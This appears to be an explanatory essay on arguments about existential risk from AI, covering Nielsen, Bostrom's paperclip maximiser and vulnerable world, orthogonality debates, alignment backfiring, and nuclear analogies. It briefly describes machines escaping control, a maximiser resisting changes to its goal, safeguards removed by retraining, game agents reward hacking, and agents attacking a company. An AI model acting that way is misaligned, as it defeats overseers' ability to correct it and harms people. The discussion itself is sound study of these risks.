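People could avoid some of this danger by refusing to build systems that act on their own. Nielsen thinks they will build them anyway, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots are all more useful when they can act without human approval. He notes that people have already let algorithms trade in financial markets, and that these algorithms contributed to a 2010 crash that wiped out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Switching a system off may also be hard. Nielsen compares it with switching off Facebook, which would be technically simple but would anger the many people and businesses that depend on it.

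### The power that understanding confers

Nielsen thinks the debate about whether machines will escape control has distracted people from a more basic problem. He argues that a deep understanding of nature lets people do many new things, and that nobody can ensure all of them are good. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine, materials science and computing possible, but it also helped make nuclear weapons possible. Physicists could not have discovered only the parts that led to semiconductors. Nielsen calls such understanding dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

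Nielsen then supposes that people build superintelligence. They will want it to discover as much as possible, because discoveries can cure diseases and make people richer. But a system that is extremely good at discovering useful truths will also discover dangerous ones, since the two are often closely related. Its developers can train it not to reveal the dangerous ones, but someone must decide which truths count as dangerous, and Nielsen expects armies, companies and advocates of free access to decide very differently.

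Safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave far more dangerous help. Nielsen thinks building an unrestricted system will always be easier than building a safe one, and that sooner or later somebody will do it. Understanding the world is a clear goal, he argues, because experiments show whether a system has succeeded. Making a system safe also requires complicated rules, and people disagree about what those rules should be.

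Nielsen concludes that the basic problem is how much power superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. Controlling the machines would determine who has that power but wouldn't reduce it. The holder could be a government, a cult, or a machine that has escaped control, so he isn't claiming that machines will stay under control or that only misuse matters. He also rejects the proposal that humans should protect themselves by enhancing their own brains, because people with vastly greater intelligence would make the same dangerous discoveries as machines.

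The argument gives even people who think rogue machines are absurd a good reason to worry about AI. It is less convincing where Nielsen treats understanding and power as nearly the same thing. Thousands of physicists understand how nuclear weapons work, but very few governments and no private groups have them, because the materials are rare and expensive. Nielsen assumes that superintelligence will remove such obstacles by acting in the physical world. It may eventually do so, but how soon and how completely will vary by technology.

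Who holds the power also matters more than Nielsen suggests. The same arsenal is much more dangerous held by a doomsday cult than by a cautious government. He can reply that no one can keep a cheap, copyable technology in cautious hands forever. His conclusion therefore depends on how cheap the most dangerous applications of superintelligence are.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, none of them black so far. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot forget an invention once it has spread.

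According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual who plans an atrocity, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

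Even a small danger could matter if it recurs with each discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that each major discovery independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unmanageable. The chance of getting through *n* discoveries safely is then 0.999ⁿ. The chance that at least one is unmanageable is about 10 per cent after 100 discoveries and about 63 per cent after 1,000.

People have survived thousands of discoveries, which is strong evidence against a high risk per discovery but only weak evidence against a small one. If a thousand discoveries had each carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving them all would have been only about 1 in 23,000, so the average risk was almost certainly lower. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 37 per cent. Even this evidence may not apply to future discoveries, because earlier ones such as the plough and the printing press did not give anyone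 comparable destructive power.

AI could affect this calculation by increasing the number of discoveries or by making them happen sooner. Suppose people would otherwise make only 100 more major discoveries before scientific progress slowed down. If AI raises that number to 1,000, the risk in the example rises from 10 to 63 per cent. If AI only brings forward discoveries that people would have made anyway, the total risk stays the same but arrives sooner.

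The second effect is to leave less time between discoveries to build defences, which can increase the danger even if the number of discoveries stays the same. A discovery that governments can manage only if they have ten years to regulate it may be unmanageable when they have one. If the shorter time raises the risk per discovery from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, the total risk from 100 discoveries rises from about 10 to 26 per cent.

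AI could also help people build defences faster, which would reduce the risk of each discovery. If it makes discoveries ten times more numerous but each one ten times less risky, the total risk stays at about 10 per cent. The effect of AI on the overall danger therefore depends on whether it speeds up protection as much as discovery. Some protective work will be hard to speed up. A medical trial may have to follow patients for years, and a treaty needs the consent of governments that distrust one another.

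### Are nuclear weapons and climate change risks from intelligence?

Nuclear weapons and climate change are useful evidence about AI only if they show that more intelligence tends to bring more danger. Both required intelligence, since no other animal could have built a reactor or a coal-fired power station, but intelligence is also necessary for hospitals and symphonies.

Nobody could have built nuclear weapons without some of the best scientific work of the twentieth century, and more physicists, or cleverer ones, would probably have built them sooner. The motive came from the war. Many of the scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but they kept working after Germany's defeat, which suggests that such a project can outlast its original purpose.

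Climate change is a weaker example. Inventors made it possible to burn coal and oil on a huge scale, but the warming comes from billions of people using fairly simple machines. More intelligence might well have reduced the harm, by revealing the problem sooner or making clean energy cheap before the world depended on fossil fuels. Organisms can also change the atmosphere with no intelligence at all, as the Late Devonian plants did. Climate change is therefore better evidence for the danger of great power without foresight or cooperation than for the danger of intelligence itself. That danger is still relevant to AI, which might increase people's power much more than their ability to cooperate.

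The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because it judges human ingenuity by its two most frightening products. Nielsen acknowledges that for every case like climate change, asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. Neither nuclear weapons nor climate change has destroyed civilisation, so both are grey in Bostrom's terms.

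Bostrom uses nuclear weapons and climate change to ask how things would have gone if the facts of nature had been slightly different. Nuclear weapons turned out to be very hard to make, but the physicists who discovered fission did not choose this. If the weapons had been easy to make, civilisation might not have survived. Likewise, the climate might have been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, in which case the world would have faced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. In both cases, people committed themselves to a technology before they knew how dangerous it was.

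An accident in 1954 supports this point. American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would release energy equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released 15 million, and radioactive fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Some of the best physicists in the world had overlooked an important part of the reaction. If a similar mistake had affected the earlier calculation about the atmosphere, and the atmosphere had been easy to ignite, nobody would have survived to correct it. The lesson for AI is that great ability does not prevent serious errors in new conditions, though one accident cannot show how often they occur.

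### What decides whether attack or defence wins?

The main objection to the argument is that intelligence also produces vaccines, treaties and better locks. If AI makes attackers and defenders equally capable, more intelligence need not mean more danger. Nielsen fears the power that AI could confer, but in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) he also describes growing up afraid of the ozone hole, acid rain and overpopulation. An international agreement largely dealt with the ozone hole, and birth control, urbanisation and better farming helped to reduce the threat of overpopulation. He now thinks pessimists often mistake their own failure to see a solution for proof that there isn't one.

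The objection is right that we can't predict who will win just from knowing that both sides have become more capable, but it would be a mistake to expect them to cancel out. The outcome depends on the kind of attack and, to a large extent, on a few features of the contest.

One reason is that an attacker may need to succeed only once. Stopping 99 per cent of burglaries is very good, because society can survive the rest, but the same record would not be enough against attacks that could each destroy civilisation. Cappelen and colleagues compare safety to hitting the bullseye in darts, which becomes much harder as the bullseye shrinks. With a powerful system, the dart can do damage almost anywhere it lands. This argument is persuasive for wars and large accidents, but less so for attacks that themselves need great precision. The failures of the novices in the biology trial suggest that some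 kinds of harm are difficult to cause.

The cost of causing harm matters too. Nielsen's example is fire, which anyone can start for nothing. He cites an estimate that Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, about five times the $55 billion they still lost to fire. Optimists can fairly point out that the protection works, since fires no longer routinely destroy whole cities. But it took centuries to develop, and much of it consists of walls, exits and water pipes that had to be built in every town. A new danger that was as cheap to start as fire but much more destructive might not allow so much time.

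Defenders also have advantages. Governments and large companies usually have more money than terrorists, and AI developers can give them new models first. A company can use AI to find weaknesses in its own software and fix them before attackers find them. This advantage is largest when a fix is quick and easy to distribute, and much smaller when millions of organisations must each act or when the weakness is in the human body, which nobody can update like software.

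Defenders also need to agree that a threat is real, because a few people's foresight does not protect a society if its leaders don't believe them. Leo Szilard foresaw the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, still told President Truman that the bomb would never go off.

Bostrom advises developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. A government might pay for better monitoring of disease outbreaks while discouraging research that would make weapons easier to build. He admits that if a technology permanently favours attack, this approach would reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it. The general solution he describes would combine surveillance thorough enough to stop any individual with global institutions strong enough to restrain any state. Both could cause disasters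 of their own, because they would help a tyrant suppress all opposition, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to replace it. Someone who doubts that black balls exist could reasonably think this solution more dangerous than the problem it is meant to solve.

### Could alignment work increase the danger?

Nielsen thinks much of the alignment work meant to reduce the danger from AI may increase it. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind people prefer. Researchers concerned about safety helped invent the method, and it made OpenAI's ChatGPT polite and useful enough to become one of the most quickly adopted products in history. That success brought enormous investment into the race to build more powerful systems.

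In his 2023 notes, Nielsen compares alignment with the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. If bombs went off at random, nobody would build them. Similarly, a reliable AI system is more attractive to customers, investors and generals than an unreliable one. At that time he was torn about practical work on real systems, which might be the only way to learn how to make them safe, but might also hasten a disaster while barely improving the chance of avoiding one.

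By 2025 he had largely made up his mind, and in June he added a postscript replying to critics, some of whom thought he meant that nobody should align superintelligence. He answers that alignment is necessary but only a subsidiary goal, as strong arms are for a swimmer, and that a swimmer who only lifts weights will eventually swim worse. He argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway, because they profit from systems that do what customers want. He therefore urges people to work on what the market neglects, such as new institutions, better defences or a slowdown. He says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hopes he is wrong.

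If companies will pay for alignment regardless, one more researcher will make little difference to how fast AI develops. That supports his advice to work on something else, but it weakens the charge that individual researchers are increasing the danger. The charge is more plausible against the first people to make a method work, who may have brought it forward by years. It also applies much better to methods that make products more pleasant to use than to research that reveals hidden faults and gives a company reasons to delay.

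Those who give priority to alignment reply that defences and institutions can only delay a catastrophe. If defences have a 1 per cent chance of failing catastrophically each year, they will probably fail within a century. An aligned superintelligence might provide a lasting remedy, because it could recognise dangerous technologies in advance, decline to develop them and guard against them more reliably than any human institution. Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes also argued to him that if one AI system will end up far more powerful than all others, its aims will matter more than anything else. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and that the work done so far has probably brought such a system closer. But he thinks the same work may have made it less likely that one system will dominate, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

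The reply is strong if there will be only one dominant system and people can align it almost perfectly. If there are many powerful systems, aligning one is not enough, because their owners will want different things and some will remove the safeguards. A single dominant system avoids this problem, but it matters whose wishes it follows. If it reliably serves one government, that government might become impossible to resist. Alignment therefore directly addresses the danger of machines escaping control, but only partly addresses misuse and rivalry. Buying time also matters, because researchers who hope to align a superintelligence need time to do it.

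Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne offer a different reason to think that safety work could backfire, presented as a philosophical puzzle. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent her fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. Likewise, if an AI system is sure to fail eventually, and later failures are worse because the system is more powerful by then, safety measures that delay the first failure do more harm than good. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

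Cappelen and colleagues consider three main replies. One is that safety may improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. Another is that people could limit the damage from a failure, but Cappelen and colleagues expect such efforts to face the same difficulties. The last is that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure, because people learn from failures and may gain a great deal from AI in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would learn fast enough, and think it rash to gamble on the benefits.

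The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose a system will certainly fail without a safety measure and do 10 units of damage. If the measure only delays the failure until it would do 20 units, it doubles the damage. But if the measure also reduces the chance of failure to 40 per cent, the expected damage falls to 8 units. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect, but an imperfect measure can still reduce the expected harm.

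The comparison with the climber also assumes that an early failure limits how high the climber later gets. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers keep their computers and knowledge after an accident. If they carry on from where they were, people suffer both the early failure and the later one. The argument works only if a small disaster would persuade developers to stop or slow down considerably.

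The climber analogy still helps in choosing between safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea even though the climber would get higher, because she could also grab them on the way down. The equivalents for AI are measures that let people notice a failure early, interrupt the system and recover. These are more valuable than measures that only make the system reliable enough for people to trust it with more power.

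## Do thought experiments help or distract?

The falling climber is one of many invented cases in the debate about AI. The best known is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that destroys the world because its only goal is to make paperclips. Some people find it the clearest explanation of how AI could be dangerous. Others think it is so silly, or so unlike real AI, that it gives people an excuse to ignore the danger.

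### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discusses the paperclip-making machine in only two short passages. One is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technology, where Bostrom warns against assuming that artificial minds would have human motives. People are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to rebel. It might equally have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal.

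Later in the paper, Bostrom explains how such a machine might come to exist. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals, so it values paperclip production above everything else. It turns the whole Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

Bostrom wanted the paperclip story to show that great intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and that a machine could destroy people without hating them. Paperclips suit this purpose because nobody is afraid of them. If he had imagined a machine built to win wars, readers could have blamed the goal. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) explains that the danger in the story comes from the intermediate steps the machine takes towards a goal that looks harmless. Bostrom later stated the ideas behind the story as two general claims, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental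 convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The story was neither a forecast nor an argument against building superintelligence. In the same paper, Bostrom concluded that overall risk would probably be lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

In Bostrom's paperclip story, the machine has the wrong goals, so it might ignore even a perfectly worded order. In a common later version, someone orders a machine to fetch paperclips and it takes the order too literally, like a genie in a fairy tale. This version wrongly suggests that a more careful order would solve the problem.

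The AI Frontiers essay *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) describes another version, in which the machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them again. This is a reply to people who think a limited goal would be safe, but it works only if the machine keeps trying to remove even the tiniest doubt. A machine that needed only 99.9 per cent certainty would soon stop.

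### How the story can mislead

Nielsen thinks many people reject the idea of a rogue machine and then wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk. They are used to technology that people control, and find it hard to believe this could change. But Nielsen's main worry, the power AI would confer, does not depend on machines escaping control.

This mistake is easy to make with the paperclip story. A reader can ask why nobody switches the machine off, or why something so clever would care about paperclips. Defenders have answers to both questions, but a reader who thinks the story is absurd may not wait to hear them. Nielsen has met sceptics who look only for small flaws that would justify dismissing the whole subject. He also blames some people who warn about AI, because they write too confidently and confuse plausible fiction with fact. These are his impressions, and he does not measure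 how often readers react this way.

The story may also mislead people who accept it, by drawing their attention away from other dangers. One participant interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praises the vivid stories in Bostrom's work but points out that a risk that is easy to talk about is not necessarily the greatest one. A story about one machine and one disaster also leaves out catastrophes that build up from many smaller harms, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* calls accumulative. The narrow focus is partly due to which of Bostrom's examples happened to become famous. His paper also warned that the creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves, but far fewer people remember that example.

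The AI Frontiers essay makes a more technical criticism. The classic arguments date from a time when the most advanced learning systems did things like rank search results. These arguments often treated a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would be compatible with human survival. But today's language models begin by learning to imitate human writing, so their goals in conversation seem vaguely human. They have also become much better at reasoning without becoming single-minded maximisers. The essay suggests that this seems to refute the worry about instrumental convergence.

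This is a good objection to treating goals as random, but the essay also gives a reason for caution. Developers now put many models through a second phase of training, which rewards them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. AlphaZero, a program trained in a similar way, mastered board games with strategies people sometimes found incomprehensible. This training rewards right answers whether or not a person would have reached them the same way, so the human-like goals a model learned earlier may drift.

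The essay appeared in May 2025, a year before the OpenAI agents attacked another company. Their behaviour resembled the part of the story that, according to the essay, language models had made doubtful, although the agents were not trying to turn the world into test scores.

Human-like goals would not make AI safe. The AI Frontiers essay points out that people, who have human goals, still fight wars over scarce resources. AI systems and people might compete for similar reasons. The essay therefore proposes legal and cultural institutions to help them cooperate, beginning with limited rights for capable AI systems to own property and make contracts. Someone who thought only about Bostrom's paperclip machine would be unlikely to consider such a proposal, because that machine has no interest in a fair bargain.

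### Does the story use "intelligence" in two senses?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from superintelligence contains a logical mistake. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
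3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the broad range of abilities that people have, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow from them.

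Müller and Cannon then consider whether one meaning of "intelligence" could work for both premises. A chess program has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it is no threat because it has no information about the world outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could play better with more computers. But if it can think that broadly, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also ask whether winning at chess matters. They imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Believers in the paperclip story expect such a machine to conclude that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not equally conclude that some things are more important than Go.

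Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could think about that goal, but argues that its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will therefore nearly always keep the goal it has.

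Häggström allows that a paperclip maximiser would change its goal in some cases. Suppose an even more powerful machine offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip within reach if it refuses. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

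He answers the Go example by distinguishing between considering a claim and believing it. Anyone can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes a person less likely to believe it. The Go machine could likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If it takes "bad" to mean only winning fewer games, it will conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself.

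This reply shows that the argument can use one meaning of intelligence throughout. It is less successful at showing that real machines would be like this, because it assumes that the machine judges everything by a single fixed goal. If a machine did give up paperclips after reflecting on what is worthwhile, Häggström would say that it had never really been a paperclip maximiser, which he admits is somewhat circular. People do not seem to have a single fixed goal, and whether AI systems will have one depends on how people build and train them.

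Häggström also concedes that he would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would make it act on them. He is sceptical that all three claims are true. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung reports a 2020 survey of philosophers that bears on two of them. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate people, so at most 41 per cent can have favoured both. Objective morality might not protect people anyway. Häggström notes that if it required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with something that felt more pleasure.

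Dung finds little comfort even in the view that moral judgements always motivate. Some people seem able to explain moral principles very well without caring about them. Philosophers who hold this view usually say that such people use moral words without making genuine moral judgements. But such people may still be dangerous. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, the harm would be the same whether or not its statement counted as a moral judgement.

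Müller and Cannon still think that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They also think existential risk is worth investigating because they might be wrong. If their objection succeeds, it removes one argument for expecting superintelligent machines to have terrible goals, but the danger of misuse remains.

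### What refuting a scenario proves

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each 50 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so a critic can fairly say that it probably won't happen. But suppose there are ten such scenarios, all independent. The chance of avoiding every one is about 0.969¹⁰, or 73 per cent, so the chance that at least one happens is about 27 per cent. If the critic proves that one of them is impossible, that chance falls only to about 25 per cent.

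Real scenarios are rarely independent, because many require the same events. If all ten share their first three steps, the chance that at least one occurs is only about 12 per cent. Refuting a shared step would also rule out all ten. A critic therefore achieves much more by attacking a claim that many scenarios depend on, such as the claim that AI will become far more capable than people, than by attacking the details of the paperclip story.

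The same arithmetic can make weak evidence look strong. If someone lists fifty independent ways AI might destroy civilisation, cannot rule any of them out, and gives each a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is about 40 per cent. If each chance is instead 1 in 10,000, the total is only about half of 1 per cent. Nobody can tell a 1 per cent chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance just by imagining the event, so the 40 per cent total comes almost entirely from a guess.

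A long list may also contain the same scenario several times. A cult that uses AI to make a virus and a terrorist group that does the same are one route to disaster if both depend on AI overcoming the same practical obstacles. Vivid details make the problem worse because they can make a story feel more likely, even though each one can only make it less likely.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by dividing the five-step scenario into ten smaller steps and calling each one 50 per cent likely. This reduces the scenario's apparent chance from 3 per cent to 0.1 per cent without any new evidence. Smaller steps should usually have higher probabilities.

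One way to test a list of scenarios is to ask whether someone could have written an equally long and convincing list about an earlier technology that turned out to be manageable. An imaginative Victorian, for example, could surely have listed fifty ways for electricity to ruin civilisation. A list about AI deserves more weight if independent evidence supports its main steps, as it does for the claim that AI systems can attack computer networks.

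### What thought experiments are good for

Physicists often imagine a surface without friction so that they can study one force at a time. Bostrom's story similarly leaves out malice, rivalry and crime, leaving only a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal. If a disaster still follows, then none of those three is necessary for one. The story does not show that a disaster is likely, since real conditions may differ from the simplified ones.

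A detailed story also exposes assumptions that a general argument can hide. Bostrom's machine has a single goal, pursues it without limit, never changes it and faces no rival strong enough to stop it. Researchers can investigate whether real AI systems have these features. Müller and Cannon could identify a possible confusion about intelligence partly because they had particular machines to examine, which gave them much more to work with than the general claim that intelligence is dangerous.

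Some thought experiments lead to predictions. If a system's abilities are separate from its goals, developers should be able to train it to pursue a foolish goal very skilfully. Dung gives examples from video games. Developers rewarded systems for scoring points, and some systems found ways to collect points without playing as intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether the same separation would hold for a system that could do a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

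Failed predictions can also count against a story. Chatbots that imitate people are not the single-minded maximisers that a reader of Bostrom might have expected, and AI Frontiers was right to treat this as evidence. The general worry that more intelligence might be dangerous is much harder to test, because it is compatible with almost anything a chatbot does.

Scenarios can also help people decide what to do. Although Nielsen objects to the emphasis on rogue machines, he explains his own view with a scenario in which a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help start a pandemic. He doesn't expect the scenario to convince anyone, but he uses it to work through objections, such as that the AI would refuse or that biology might not allow such a virus. He thinks the best objection is that society would prevent the attack in other ways, for instance by controlling the equipment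 that makes genetic material and checking orders for dangerous sequences. A government could adopt these measures, but nobody could have worked them out from the claim that intelligence brings power.

Nielsen also gives an example of scientists who acted on an imagined danger. Mirror bacteria would be copies of ordinary bacteria in which every molecule was a mirror image of the usual one. Nobody has made them, but some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could cause a mass extinction. Until recently, other researchers were working on basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity, but many of them then helped publish a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They could take the scenario seriously because they already knew a lot about how immune systems recognise bacteria. Nobody knows nearly as much about the goals of future machines, so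 the paperclip story deserves less trust as a guide to action.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection is that any discussion of human extinction, however sensible, draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday for this reason, and suggested that such talk helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

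*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, sets out the charge in detail. According to its supporters, talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies direct public discussion towards the future.
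- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws for AI that does not yet exist.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose roughly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long influenced policy, usually while playing down the risks. The governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics has grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it have continued to receive funding.

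The paper concludes that the charge is largely unsupported, but accepts that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might reduce present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe. The paper's examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but not how much more politicians would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislators still spent time on the bill that the governor vetoed. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral judge.

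Experiments can test part of the charge more directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys with a total of 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They divided the participants in each survey into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

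Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This is modest evidence against the idea that such warnings mostly make people dismiss the danger, although news headlines are very different from thought experiments like the paperclip story.

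The headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, they increased the rating of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the result closest to distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had planned 69 tests across the three studies, so some were likely to give striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the larger third study, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in that study thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

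These are good reasons to doubt that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or false information. But participants could give both kinds of risk the highest score, while a minister with one hour for a meeting or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Participants also gave their ratings soon after reading, so the studies cannot show the effect of years of news coverage. A better test of the charge would track how governments, newspapers and funders divided their time and money.

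In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that Nature's editors overlooked a basic rule of safety. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching it in cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Because an AI catastrophe might kill eight billion people, compared with the seven who died on Challenger, Price thinks that anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs to be extremely confident.

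One objection is that people could then demand almost any precaution by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this can be a problem but thinks it does not apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. His case therefore depends partly on those estimates, which deserve less trust if they come from adding up scenarios with little evidence behind them.

Price's rule helps decide which dangers deserve investigation, but not how to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and harms that are already happening. He wants people to work on both, because decisions about today's AI may limit what anyone can do about later systems. For example, a regulator with the staff and legal powers to inspect a biased hiring program would be better prepared to inspect a more dangerous system than a regulator starting from nothing.

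## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

Price compared AI with the space shuttle, but people who write about preventing an AI catastrophe more often compare it with nuclear weapons. The two have much in common. Both grew out of basic science and have peaceful as well as military uses. Fission powers reactors and bombs, and a model that helps design drugs might also help design a pathogen. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over nuclear weapons, and the United States and China are competing over AI. Both technologies could cause harm worldwide. Some of the scientists responsible for them also warned of the dangers, including Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr for the bomb and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for AI.

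These similarities make the comparison reasonable, but they do not show that AI is dangerous. Aircraft also had civil and military uses, and great powers competed to build them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that between 1920 and 1945 people also proposed putting aviation under international control. Bombers killed many people, but aircraft alone never threatened to end civilisation. Any argument that AI is dangerous has to rest on what AI can do. Nuclear history is more useful as evidence of how scientists and governments behave once they believe a technology could end civilisation.

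### Which differences matter?

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons may affect how dangerous AI is, or it may only mean that a policy designed for one will not work for the other. Critics of the comparison often don't distinguish between these two kinds of difference.

A nuclear weapon does one thing, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses are harmless. This weakens the claim that AI is dangerous a little, because an AI system is much less likely than a bomb to be a threat. It does much more to weaken the case for copying nuclear policy. Even in the 1940s, supporters of international control rejected an outright ban on nuclear technology because they hoped for cheap electricity and new medicines. AI is already a far larger industry than nuclear power was then. Generality may also make rivalry between countries worse. A country that can always strike back after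 a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage.

Nuclear weapons also require materials that are very hard to produce. Separating the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but spreads much faster and more cheaply. Easy copying makes a dangerous model more dangerous. It also makes nuclear policy harder to apply to AI, because governments cannot guard a file as they guard uranium.

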